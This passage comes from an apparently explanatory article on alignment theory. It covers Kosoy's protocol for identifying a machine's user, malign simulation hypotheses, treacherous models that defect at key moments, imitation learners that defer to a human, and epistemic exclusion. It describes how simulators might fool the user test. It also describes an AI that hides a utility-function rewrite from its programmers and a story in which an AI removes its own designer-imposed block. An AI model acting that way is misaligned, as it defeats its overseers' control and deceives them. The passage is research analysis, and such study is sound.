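In the first version of the protocol, a classifier sorts precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. It should classify humans as benign and the cat as irrelevant, since the cat would be in the machine's past even without a simulation. A civilisation that simulates universes should have a g-factor far above any human's, which would mark it as malign. The classifier could also use an agent's computing resources and a rough model of the human brain. The machine discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

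Kosoy asks that the classifier catch most of the malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability. The share it has to catch depends on how far they lead the plain hypothesis. In one version of the earlier physicalist example, the simulation hypothesis led by 38 bits. If the classifier missed one malign hypothesis in a million, the rest would still lead by about 18 bits, or more than 200,000 to one. To put the plain hypothesis ahead, the classifier would have to miss fewer than one in 275 billion. Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because it requires knowledge from outside computer science.

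The classifier treats all humans alike, so Kosoy added a causal test to identify the user. Suppose the machine displays one of 1,024 symbols at random. If the owner reads the screen, what she sees carries 10 bits of information about the machine's action. The machine can then determine which agents it could influence, and be influenced by in return, within a time t. This loop might take two seconds with the owner and an hour with a neighbour, but it would take at least eight years with someone four light years away. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the shortest loop.

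By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and no longer thought it needed a model of human cognition. A superimitator is an agent that takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. In this version, the machine starts up in a room with its user, where each can respond to the other almost at once. Any agent whose feedback loop with the machine is shorter than a fixed threshold counts as a user, and the machine discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user.

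#### Combining the utility functions

The remaining hypotheses may still differ on who the user is or what she wants. In the simplest version, the machine maximises expected utility, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user to evaluate outcomes under that hypothesis. This requires a common scale for the utility functions, and there is no neutral way to choose one. In the first outline, Kosoy suggests either normalising the functions somehow or letting the hypotheses vote on policies, with votes proportional to their prior probability.

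*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds Nash bargaining between the possible users, which chooses the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over a disagreement point, the result if they reach no agreement. Multiplying one user's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the same outcome is chosen. But the disagreement point is the policy the machine would have chosen by expected utility, which does depend on the scale, so bargaining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

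### One simulation hypothesis in three steps

Suppose that, under one hypothesis, Mu (the alien superintelligence from the earlier example) exactly simulates the garden, the owner and the machine. Mu wants the machine's unsimulated counterpart to leave a million planets bare.

The machine first finds its precursors, which are the agents that could have prevented it from existing. Both Mu and the simulated owner qualify, since Mu could have used its computer for something else and the owner could have left the machine in its box. The owner counts even though she is simulated, because on the physicalist account a world that runs her program contains her.

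The second step depends on the version. The original classifier should recognise Mu as malign, so the machine discards the hypothesis and takes no utility function from it. In the 2023 version, the result depends on who is present. If Mu only starts the computation and then leaves it alone, the owner is the sole user and the machine keeps the hypothesis.

In the third step, the machine infers the owner's utility function and acts on it. Even if the machine is 99% sure that Mu is simulating it, it may still plant the gardens, because under this protocol simulating the machine does not by itself make Mu its user.

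Mu could try something else. The table applies the two versions to five strategies, assuming that the classifier and the user test work as intended:

| Mu's strategy | Original version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the owner exactly and stay out | Discard | Use the owner's utility function |
| Compute the owner exactly and also respond to the machine within the threshold | Discard | Discard, because there are two users |
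| Compute the owner too roughly to count as an agent and stay out | Discard | Discard, because there is no user |
| Replace the owner with a muman, a puppet that Mu controls | Discard | Use Mu's utility function |
| Compute a different woman, who acts like the owner but wants bare planets | Discard | Use that woman's utility function |

The original version gives the right answer every time only because the table assumes a classifier that nobody can build yet. This version could also fail if the simulators were our descendants, since it might classify them as benign humans and count their wishes along with the owner's.

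The 2023 version can discard too many hypotheses. If the owner's cat is in the room and scores high enough to count as an agent, the plain hypothesis has two users, so the machine discards it. The remaining hypotheses may include one in which Mu is the only user. Kosoy warns that designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure the room contains no agents besides the user.

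The owner could not easily correct such a mistake either. Kosoy lists as a weakness that once the machine is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to her only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

### Soto's objections

Martín Soto, who had summarized the protocol, published a critique of it and discussed the critique with Kosoy in the comments. He worried mainly that the machine still has to search an enormous space of hypotheses and remove the dangerous ones. An attacker can resemble a human as closely as the details of that search allow, so a rough model of human thought would give little protection. Because the machine's actions depend on its hypotheses, he suspected that finding a safe set of hypotheses could be as hard as finding a safe program.

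He also doubted that the machine could tell which programs a world runs. Suppose one program searches for a model of a mathematical theory, which would prove that the theory is consistent, and another searches for a contradiction in it. Only one can succeed. If the world runs the first, then imagining a different result for the second also changes what the world should look like, so the second seems to be running too. Soto then had the second program simulate a person who gets an electric shock if the theory contains a contradiction, and report whether the person screams. The machine might conclude that this person exists wherever someone runs the first search. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, such as everything they say and do. If the world shows no trace of those, the machine will not find a person there.

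#### Simulators in the room

After Kosoy said she no longer relied on a model of human thought, Soto turned to the test for identifying the user. A simulator could read each of the machine's outputs before the owner did, perhaps by slowing the simulation down, and then make tiny changes to what the machine saw next. To the machine, this would be the shortest possible loop between its outputs and its inputs.

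Kosoy answered that the protocol looks for agents below a threshold instead of picking the closest one. If a simulator joins the loop, it becomes a second user, and the machine discards the hypothesis. Soto asked whether simulators might get below the threshold and push the owner above it. Kosoy said they couldn't, because a simulation has to match what the machine would see if the simulated world were real, or the data will refute it. The simulation therefore has to compute the owner and the machine responding to each other, and the simulators can't loosen that loop.

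Soto thought this held only if the machine knew every detail of its surroundings. If it was uncertain about parts of the owner's brain, for instance, simulators could delay the signals slightly. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would leave the owner below the threshold. If the threshold is ten seconds and the owner normally responds in two, simulators would have to add eight seconds, which the machine would notice.

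Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that computes the owner so roughly that the owner doesn't register as an agent. Mu could then be the only user. The protocol might need to define roughly simulated agents so that they could also count as users. Or any imitation good enough to fool the machine might have to be an agent with goals close to the owner's, and the protocol wouldn't need to change. Kosoy said that settling this probably required more of the mathematics. Her argument from refutation doesn't settle it, because the data constrain only what the machine can see, and Mu might produce the right images without computing everything behind them.

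### The comparison with cryptography

Soto worried about the number of possible attacks. Kosoy replied that cryptographers have protocols that are secure against every attack, given the assumptions of their models and some very likely conjectures about which problems are hard to compute. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of that kind, or at least a well-supported conjecture. Soto accepted that a large variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible.

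He was right to accept it. Cryptographers define what an attacker would have to achieve, then prove that anyone who achieved it could also solve a problem that experts believe is intractable. Because the proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, they don't list attacks and block them one at a time.

But PreDCA has no such proof and lacks several things a proof would need. Nobody has defined mathematically what counts as success for a simulator, because the definitions of user, precursor and agent are still provisional. Cryptographic proofs also usually assume that the attacker's computing power is limited, while a simulator may have vastly more than the machine. Some encryption methods, such as the one-time pad, resist even unlimited computing power. The one-time pad combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, and it works because the attacker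 doesn't have the key. A simulator running the machine has the machine's code, prior and threshold, so the machine has no comparable secret.

A proof for PreDCA would have to rely instead on the requirement that a simulation match everything the machine observes. That requirement still allows the case in the last row of the table, in which Mu simulates a complete woman who waters her tomatoes every morning, says everything the owner says, and would choose bare planets if she could. She would be a genuine agent in a genuine loop with the machine, and no image would distinguish her from the owner. Finding or designing her would take computing power but need not add much to the length of the hypothesis.

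A commenter on the protocol raised a related problem. The machine will use shortcuts to find good hypotheses, and a fault in those shortcuts could favour a hypothesis that gets the human slightly wrong in a way that affects what the machine does. Kosoy replied that the machine would use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis. She also hoped that a theorem about agreement would rule out undesirable hypotheses.

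Even a complete proof would be only as good as its assumptions. Kosoy's example is a provably secure system whose user chooses a birthday as the password.

### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy has in mind a theorem that would make a classifier of simulators unnecessary. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture: two physicalist agents in the same universe that have similar priors and share most of their evidence will converge to similar beliefs. It resembles Robert Aumann's theorem that two people with the same prior cannot disagree about a probability if their estimates are common knowledge between them.

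Cartesian agents can disagree because each starts from its own inputs, which is why the Holy One could believe in simulators while the milkmaid did not.

Kosoy's argument for agreement concerns two physicalists, Alice and Bob, who can observe each other closely. If simulators in some universe want to reproduce Alice's experiences, they also have to compute Bob, since she is watching him. As a physicalist, Bob thinks he may be in any world that runs his program, so he has the same reason as Alice to take that universe seriously, even though the simulators have no interest in him.

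If the conjecture is true, every hypothesis the machine ends up with will contain the owner in a position that identifies her as the user. She would also believe these hypotheses if she could reason as well as the machine. The machine could still settle on a simulation hypothesis, but it would go on serving her under that hypothesis.

Kosoy uses this to define an aligned machine as one that approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. This standard can work even for a machine that knows more than she does, because a machine that starts from her beliefs and gathers more evidence can reach better conclusions than hers. Judged by her own beliefs, no other standard would be better.

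#### Objections to the conjecture

Simulators may be able to fool the machine with a copy of its owner that is too rough for the real owner to recognise as herself. She would then have no reason to think she was in that universe, and the argument about Alice and Bob would fail. Kosoy doubts that such a rough copy could deceive the machine indefinitely, but suggests that the agent detector could accept rough copies if necessary.

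In a follow-up to her first outline, Kosoy also raised the possibility that the theorem guarantees agreement only between agents whose utility functions are already similar. That would be circular, because the machine is supposed to get its utility function by agreeing with the owner about who the owner is. She hoped for a solution like the one in logic, where Löb's theorem shows that two programs will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove the other will.

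It is also unclear whether people are physicalist agents. If they aren't, a proof about two physicalists would not apply to the owner and her machine. Kosoy considers building a machine whose hypotheses give a special place to the user's point of view instead of its own, but says this idea is at a very early stage.

The owner's prior may also differ from the machine's. Kosoy compares this to using two different universal machines, and expects the difference not to matter as long as both agents can learn from their mistakes. But the world contains traps, so the difference could matter in practice, and the protocol may have to rely more on the owner's prior.

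The owner knows that she would rather have gardens, so she can reject any hypothesis in which she secretly wants bare planets. The machine can't observe her preference directly, so it might share nearly all her evidence and still lack the one fact it needs. A proof would have to show that the shared evidence is enough to determine what she wants as well as where she is.

### What later work has changed

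Notes added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* change the names again, calling the protocol Computational Superimitation and the theory behind it Formal Computational Realism. They also report a "seemingly satisfactory" solution to the monotonicity problem. The solution matters because a machine that could not count the running of a program as a loss would ignore part of what its user wanted.

In a later review of the article, Kosoy listed new results on quantum mechanics, learning with sets of probabilities, and how long computations take, and a new approach to systems with several agents. She did not list a proof of the agreement conjecture. The conjecture also lacks an exact statement, because it concerns agents converging to similar beliefs after seeing evidence, and the physicalist theory has no general rule for updating beliefs. Kosoy says in a footnote that she means agreement in some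 behavioural sense, which she has yet to define.

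## Acting only when the probable hypotheses agree

A proof of Kosoy's agreement conjecture would guarantee that the owner appears in every hypothesis the machine ends up with. Until someone finds one, designers could let the machine keep all its hypotheses, including those about simulators, but have it act only when the action is acceptable under hypotheses that together hold nearly all the probability. Otherwise, the machine asks a person. Kosoy calls this a confidence threshold.

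Suppose the threshold is 99%. If hypotheses with 99.5% of the probability approve of watering the tomatoes, the machine waters them. If simulation hypotheses with 97% approve of digging them up but the plain hypothesis, with the other 3%, does not, the machine asks the owner. Under Dewey's rule, the machine would usually have dug them up.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a detailed version of this idea for a machine that imitates a person, whom they call the demonstrator. The machine's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. Each one gives a probability to every action she might take after any possible history. At each step the machine does the following:

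1. It updates the weight of each model according to how well the model predicted the demonstrator's past actions. Actions the machine chose by itself do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a very small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
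4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, the machine lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose four models of the gardener have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The fourth model has only 1% of the combined weight, so the machine drops it. The third has 9% out of 99%, or about 0.09, so it stays. The kept models might make these predictions:

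| | Water | Prune | Dig up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The machine waters with 10% probability, prunes with 10% probability, and hands the decision to the owner with the remaining 80%. It will not dig up the tomatoes on its own. The result would be the same even if the third model held 80% of the weight and the first two held 10% each, because all three would still be in the kept set.

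Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem in which an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and leaves if some other pattern explains the recommendations more than 100 times better. This gives 3^12 (about half a million) models of the employee. With α at 10^(−14), the imitator asked for her help an average of about 487 times per run. Each run had 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

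#### What the theorems guarantee

Write w for the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, A for the number of possible actions, and θ_t for the probability that the machine asks at step t. The two central results are

P(the machine always keeps the true model) ≥ 1 − α/w

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

The first result shows that if designers set α to a hundredth of w, the true model has at least a 99% chance of staying in the kept set for the machine's whole lifetime. While it stays there, the machine is never more likely to take a given action itself than the demonstrator would be.

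The second result limits how often the machine asks. The sum over the machine's infinite lifetime is finite on average, so it asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. The first result is not enough without this limit, because a machine that always asked would be perfectly safe but useless.

The bound is very loose. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit in the length of the true model multiplies it by about 16. If w = 1/1,024, α = w/100 and there are two actions, the bound is about 5 × 10^19. Since no term in the sum can exceed one, the machine could ask at every one of its first 5 × 10^19 decisions without exceeding the bound, which would take more than a trillion years at one decision a second. In the restaurant example, the bound is about 10^50 if all models start with equal weight, while the imitator needed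 487 questions. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

The results also rest on three assumptions:

- One of the machine's models is exactly right about the demonstrator. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person perfectly.
- For the stronger results about how events unfold, the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the machine or the demonstrator chose it.
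- The designers set α below w, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. They therefore have to estimate w, and the paper offers no general guidance on how to do so.

In the comments on Michael Cohen's forum post presenting the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Kosoy questioned the second assumption. A person pressing a button and a machine pressing it are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference. She also pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

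### How much dissent the machine can ignore

The condition that α be smaller than w is one case of a limit on any confidence threshold. Suppose that, after all the evidence so far, the true hypothesis has a probability of 2^(−k), and the rest belongs to simulation hypotheses under which the same harmful action is acceptable. Only the true hypothesis counts against the action, so a machine that ignores opposing hypotheses with a total probability of 2^(−k) will do what the simulators want. The total probability it ignores must therefore be smaller than 2^(−k).

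The table gives three cases. Its last two columns apply the imitation theorems with two actions, α = 2^(−k)/100, and the current weights treated as the new prior. At most 1/α models can be kept, because each must hold a share of at least α.

| k | Share of the true hypothesis | Agreement needed | Models kept, at most | Bound on asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in about 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 10^5 | 5 × 10^19 |
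| 30 | 1 in about a billion | over 99.9999999% | about 10^11 | 6 × 10^43 |
| 100 | 1 in about 10^30 | a figure with 30 nines | about 10^32 | 10^128 |

The middle row shows the limit of 99.9999999%, or about 30 bits, that Christiano gave when he discussed physicalism with Kosoy. The 99.999% that he discussed on Arbital corresponds to a k of only about 17. The 262-bit lead in the earlier invented example is far beyond the last row.

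More data does not always reduce k. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which normally raises the true model's weight quickly. If half the weight belongs to models that confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. But the paper also describes a bad case in which many models each disagree with the true one at only one step. Each observation then refutes only one of them, and the true model's weight barely rises. Simulators who predict honestly until an important moment would produce this case deliberately.

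#### Kosoy's dilemma

A commenter on Kosoy's story about the Holy One suggested that an AI should notice when its motivations conflict, then either keep looking for a plan that seems good in every respect or stop and let a human supervisor decide. Kosoy replied that if the AI stops at every tiny conflict, it will always stop. If the designers allow some margin for conflict, the malign hypotheses will determine what the AI does, because a Cartesian agent finds them astronomically more probable.

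With k = 30, the gardening machine may ignore less than a billionth of the probability, so any group of hypotheses that together hold a billionth of it can make the machine ask before it waters anything. Such a group might include the hypotheses that the owner developed a tomato allergy overnight or that today's water is contaminated. The machine can refute these hypotheses by asking, but there may be hundreds of millions of them. If the designers let it ignore one part in a million instead, it will ask much less often, but it will also ignore the plain hypothesis.

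In the comments on michaelcohen's post, Kosoy sketched a rule that makes the trade-off explicit for the simple case of two actions and hypotheses that predict with certainty. The designers supply δ, a lower bound on the true hypothesis's prior probability, and ε, an upper bound on the combined prior probability of all malign hypotheses. The machine discards every hypothesis below δ and adds up the prior probability of the remaining hypotheses that support each action. It acts if one total exceeds the other by more than ε, because removing all the malign hypotheses could not reverse that lead. Otherwise, it asks. If ε is 5%, it acts on totals of 60% and 30% but asks when they are 47% and 44%.

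The number of questions the agent must ask under such a rule grows with ε/δ, the gap between the malign hypotheses and the true one. Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settles how many questions are needed when the person behaves predictably. For someone who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of the ratio, because a malign hypothesis could then do harm through small shifts in its probabilities. He thought the main open problem was whether the ratio is small enough that anyone could answer that many questions.

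### The dispute over the size of the gap

In the same comments, Christiano put a significant probability on a ratio of 2^100 or more, and he believed that Yudkowsky agreed. He argued that if a good model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous model, which predicts correctly until an error serves its purpose. It would be more surprising if the shortest versions of the two were within a ten-millionth of a percent of each other, which is still a thousand bits. He described himself as much more agnostic than Cohen about this.

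Cohen's best guess was that the difference is negative, meaning the intended model is shorter. A treacherous model has to predict what the person would really do and also determine when to deviate from that. The part that predicts what the person would do is itself a model, and he thought it must be simpler than the whole.

Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Cohen is right about a program written out in full, since deleting the treacherous part would make it shorter, but not about a few lines of physics that lead to a civilisation, because those lines contain no treacherous part to delete.

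Kosoy first argued that the ratio could be large only if a simulation hypothesis made the laws of physics much shorter. In that case, she thought, we would almost certainly be in a simulation and have bigger problems than AI. She later marked this as a mistake and accepted Christiano's point that the gap can come from a shorter bridge rule instead. In response, she proposed giving bridge rules a separate budget.

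#### One heavy model or many light ones

As michaelcohen pointed out, one question is enough to catch a single treacherous model at the moment it deviates, even if it has a million times the weight of the true model. The agent may need many questions when many treacherous models each outweigh the true one. If the true model has a prior weight of 1/N, up to about N others may start out heavier, and removing them all can take N questions if they err one at a time.

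Cohen thought this unlikely in practice because most of the higher-weighted models would contain no information about people and would mispredict immediately. At least half of them, he wrote, would not have predicted the paragraph he was typing. As long as each question eliminates at least half of the remaining models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of N. With N = 2^100, halving the candidates each time takes 100 questions, whereas removing them one by one takes about 10^30.

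Christiano accepted that the number would be logarithmic "for a while", but thought the models left at the end would be the competent ones, and that there would be many of them. If one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding up to 100 meaningless bits to it gives around 2^100 treacherous models that are all still shorter.

They then disagreed about when these models would deviate. Cohen expected them to choose the same few moments, because some decisions matter much more than others, and a single question at such a moment would expose them all. Spreading out their attempts would use up the owner's willingness to answer, which would help them as a group, but the first to try would gain nothing. Christiano thought a competent simulator would avoid a crowded moment because the disagreement there would make the machine ask. He argued that if the owner will answer a billion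 questions and a billion competent models are working against her, she should expect to lose at least as much as she would from a deviation at the billionth-best opportunity.

Cohen answered that the machine decides whether to ask after the models have made their predictions. If α is low enough, it will ask whenever a model with enough weight to matter deviates, so none of them can succeed. Their only chance would be for others to sacrifice themselves first and for the designers then to quietly raise α. Another commenter suggested that the models might coordinate and all wait until the machine no longer consulted the true one. Cohen replied that if α is low enough, the machine never stops consulting the true model.

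He is right about the machine as the theorem describes it. Christiano's argument applies to an owner who will answer only a limited number of questions, as any real owner would. At k = 30, a large organisation might conceivably answer the billion questions required. At k = 100, everyone alive, each answering one question a second, would need about 4 trillion years.

The machine would also need enough computing power to run the models. Christiano noted that efficient methods such as training a neural network tend to find one good hypothesis and run only that, so a threshold could multiply the computation needed by the same ratio ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training a varied population of networks and checking whether they agree, or training a second network to give the opposite prediction and seeing how hard that is. A commenter objected that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same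 errors, and may do so more as they grow. If the networks all settled on the same simulation hypothesis, they would agree and the machine would not ask.

### Imitating the owner instead of serving her goals

The theorem is about a machine that copies what a person does, whereas the gardening machine tries to infer what its owner wants and then pursue it. The two machines react very differently to the same simulation hypothesis.

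Suppose Mu runs an exact simulation of the garden and never interferes. An imitator that believes this will predict that the owner waters her tomatoes, and will water them too. Even if the imitator gives this hypothesis a probability of 99.9999999%, it is harmless, because it makes the same predictions as the true one. The value learner also makes those predictions, but it takes the behaviour it sees as evidence of Mu's wishes and leaves the planets bare.

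Asking the owner is also more informative for the imitator than for the value learner. The imitator can only go wrong if one of its models predicts something the owner would not do, and if it asks at that moment, her choice is evidence against that model. The value learner learns nothing by asking whether to plant gardens, because a muman would give the same answer as the owner. With a strict threshold, it will therefore ask again about every later planet on which she and Mu disagree. The theorem's guarantee that questions become rarer does not apply to the value learner.

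In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a more general case for imitators that does not depend on asking. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would use such control to let everyone die. A machine that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. They conclude that anyone who expects an advanced imitator to cause human extinction needs to give a very careful argument.

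One of the arguments they answer is Christiano's, which they call the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be staging everything he saw. They compare three explanations of a record of human behaviour:

1. This is how planet Earth works, and this is where on Earth the record comes from.
2. The record comes from an important and exploitable world. That world is Earth, and this is the place on it.
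3. Intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting records from important and exploitable worlds. They happened to choose Earth, and this place on it.

The second and third contain the same instructions for picking out Earth and the place where the record was made, and differ only in that the third adds a civilisation that decides to broadcast such things. Cohen and Hutter therefore think the second is much simpler. Since it predicts what people really do, its weight would count on the honest side, and k would be small or there would be no gap at all.

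This is a more careful version of the competing program Cohen had described to Christiano earlier, which has the same short list of targets as the simulators. It still doesn't settle whether a program can define an "important and exploitable world" in fewer bits than it takes to start a civilisation that will work out the definition for itself. Cohen and Christiano had disagreed on this by dozens of bits.

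Their other points are weaker. They write that the beings would have to be "immune to concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense", but Christiano estimates that a civilisation that makes the attempt only 1% of the time gives up just 7 bits. They also argue that if the third explanation were the simplest, people should believe it about their own lives. Kosoy answered a similar objection by saying that simulators have reason to target the Holy One but little reason to target a milkmaid.

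A machine that imitates its owner can do little that she could not. She has never laid out gardens on a million planets, and a perfect copy of her would not know how to do it either. Christiano suggested that a faithful imitator might get around this limit by simulating HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. His suggestion assumed a computer more powerful than any that could exist, and he thought HCH would probably not be aligned with what people want.

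### A single irreversible decision

Suppose the owner's machine has to decide once about all one million planets, and nobody can undo the result. Earlier formal work on imitation assumes an environment that restarts, so it does not cover this case. Cohen and colleagues compare such restarts to giving a driver a new car after every crash, and their own theorems assume no restarts.

Say that the owner would leave the planets bare with a probability of p, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. While the true model is in the kept set, the imitator chooses this by itself with a probability of at most p. It asks with a probability of θ, and she then makes her own mistake with a probability of p. Together,

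P(bare planets) ≤ p + θ·p ≤ 2p

The machine can therefore at most double the owner's risk on any one decision, and it will never take an action that she would never take. This protection applies from the first dangerous decision, because the machine asks her beforehand instead of relying on someone to notice the mistake afterwards. The owner does not have to know which decision is right, only to make one, as she would have without the machine.

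The protection is much weaker for disasters that build up over many decisions, because small excesses can multiply. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event stays unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, but the required probability is extremely small. With the same numbers as before (w = 1/1,024, α = w/100 and two actions), their bound falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about 1 in 10^1,600,000. The requirement is even stricter for longer periods. If an event has a probability of exactly zero under the demonstrator, the bound is also zero.

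A value learner with a threshold has no comparable guarantee. Suppose it acts without asking whenever the hypotheses that disagree have a total probability of at most 0.1%. If it gives the simulation hypotheses 99%, it will ask, and the planets will get their gardens as long as it obeys the answer. If k is 30, it will leave the planets bare without asking.

The imitator fails in the same way if its designers misjudge the weight of the true model. Suppose they believe that k is 30 and set α at 2^(−37). If k is really 40, then α/w is 2³, or 8, and the first theorem's lower bound on the probability that the true model stays in the kept set is −7, which guarantees nothing. The designers would get no warning beforehand, because the remaining models would all agree and the imitator does not ask when its models agree.

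Asking may do irreversible harm. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking never makes a safe course of action unsafe, though she added that people should question this assumption. Christiano worried that many well-designed systems might all stop and wait for people at once. If a fire is spreading towards the greenhouse while the owner is asleep, a machine that waits for her answer will let it burn.

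## Keeping the agent from considering simulations or from acting on them

A confidence threshold stops working once simulation hypotheses have nearly all the probability. Three other proposals change what the agent considers or how it chooses actions, without changing its prior. Designers could prevent the agent from thinking about simulators, make it reluctant to think about them, or let it believe in simulators but have it act as if there were none.

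### Barring the subject from thought

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* advises designers to build the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens. The advice applies to limited AIs, which carry out particular tasks for people, not to a "Sovereign", which acts on its own judgement. No known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, so in Yudkowsky's view the designers would lose little.

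Yudkowsky lists four dangers. The AI might come to believe that it is in a simulation. It might model a hostile superintelligence in so much detail that the model gets out of control. It might give in to blackmail, for example by concluding that a simulator will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own utility function and hides the change from its programmers. Or it might model aliens in such detail that they have experiences and can suffer, which he calls mindcrime. An AI that never took up the subject would avoid all four.

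The advice suits the way an acausal attack works. A critic of such scenarios pointed out that a distant simulator cannot send a hint to the original machine, and cannot send one to the copy without making the two differ. The machine therefore has to work out for itself that the simulator exists and what the simulator wants, and if it never starts this reasoning, the simulator cannot influence it.

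Christiano was not worried about the first danger. In comments on the same text, which is also online as *distant SIs*, he argued that it matters only if letting an AI speculate about aliens is a much better way to get a powerful AI than what its designers were already doing. He thought a system with that much computing power would probably also be thinking about how to think. The concern would then be whether it judges its own robustness correctly, which designers more or less have to ensure anyway. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a powerful AI whose preferences make it use only a fraction of its ability. A hostile mind inside it could be dangerous despite being smaller, because it would use all of its ability.

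#### Epistemic exclusion

Yudkowsky (2015) named the general idea in *Epistemic exclusion*. An AI has an epistemic exclusion if it does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way that sacrifices accuracy. He thought that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion, which is one the AI would not want to remove.

It is difficult to keep an agent from learning a particular fact because most facts are connected to many others. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a very good mathematician who never finds out whether 333 is prime. Adding the digits gives 9, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) also shows that it isn't prime. To keep the mathematician ignorant, the designers would have to interfere with ordinary arithmetic wherever it could reveal the answer.

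Another example is an AI that predicts everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. It would probably build something that worked as a model of the basement without technically being one, because that would improve its other predictions.

The gardening machine is under less pressure of this kind, because a simulator who never interferes makes no difference to any camera image, whereas a basement affects the water bill and the noises in the kitchen. The machine would investigate because it wants to serve the right person, and whether it is in a simulation bears directly on who that is. Arbital therefore calls on designers to remove the instrumental pressure to think about simulations as well as the question itself, which would otherwise come up naturally, for instance when the AI considered why astronomers have found no sign of aliens.

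Yudkowsky also notes that an exclusion with a practical purpose need not be perfect. The designers could accept some loss of accuracy elsewhere, and the AI could know a little about aliens as long as it did not model them closely. But even a little knowledge may be enough to mislead a value learner. The Oracle in Matolcsi's story relied on little more than a guess at how common the aliens' values were.

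#### An AI that removes the block

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes how an exclusion might fail. A limited AI, slightly smarter than its makers, has good first-order preferences and is blocked from thinking about distant superintelligences. It reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose slow replies suggest that he may be signalling from outside the Earth. The AI notices that it is in a similar position. People can mostly assume that other people are human because they are the same kind of creature. The AI is a different kind, so it has to check whether its makers really are the humans it values.

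While checking, the AI finds the block. Well-meaning designers are the obvious source, but hostile superintelligences posing as humans would also have a reason to install the same block. The AI judges that it must rule this out, so it removes the block, and from then on nobody controls how its defences against such reasoning develop.

The story assumes that the block is incomplete, since a complete one would keep the AI from suspecting that aliens installed it. The story also assumes that the AI can edit its own reasoning. So it is an argument against partial exclusion, the only kind Yudkowsky thought might be necessary in practice. Its conclusion that robustness would be easier has less support because the post, as it states, offers no method for making an AI robust.

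The commenter who questioned Kosoy about metacosmology thought an AI might become robust to acausal attacks by itself. He asked why, if Kosoy could invent a theory that resists these attacks, a capable AI couldn't invent one too or read hers. Kosoy answered by pointing to the inner physicalist, which could resist the simulators but might have a harmful goal of its own.

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano called it "pretty futile" to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that humans can imagine. He was much more optimistic about straightforward strategies for preventing the harm, and he traced the disagreement to different expectations about how such systems will be built. Yudkowsky's page had also suggested alarms that go off when an AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences imagining how to hack it. Such an alarm would not have to prevent the thought,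 but it would have to recognise it in time for someone to act.

#### Listing what the machine may think about

Designers might define the permitted subjects instead of the forbidden one. A piece of fiction reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* sets out principles that an imaginary civilisation would follow if it had to build a limited AI in a hurry. One is that any boundary inside the system should specify what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. Another is that the AI should learn only what its task requires and keep subjects separate, since many threats come from reasoning across them.

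The piece applies its principles to a case in which the AI starts to suspect that it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will give it the worst possible score unless it writes its solution in a way that influences its operators. Since there may be far more copies of the AI in boxes than in its home world, it might decide that the home world is not worth considering. Several of the principles are each supposed to prevent this independently. One limits utilities to a range from 0 to 1, so that no threat can be unboundedly bad. Another sets a floor of 0.0001% on the probabilities the AI works with, and has it raise an error if something less likely still seems to matter. The piece recommends a simpler and much broader defence, which is that the AI should not model other minds at all.

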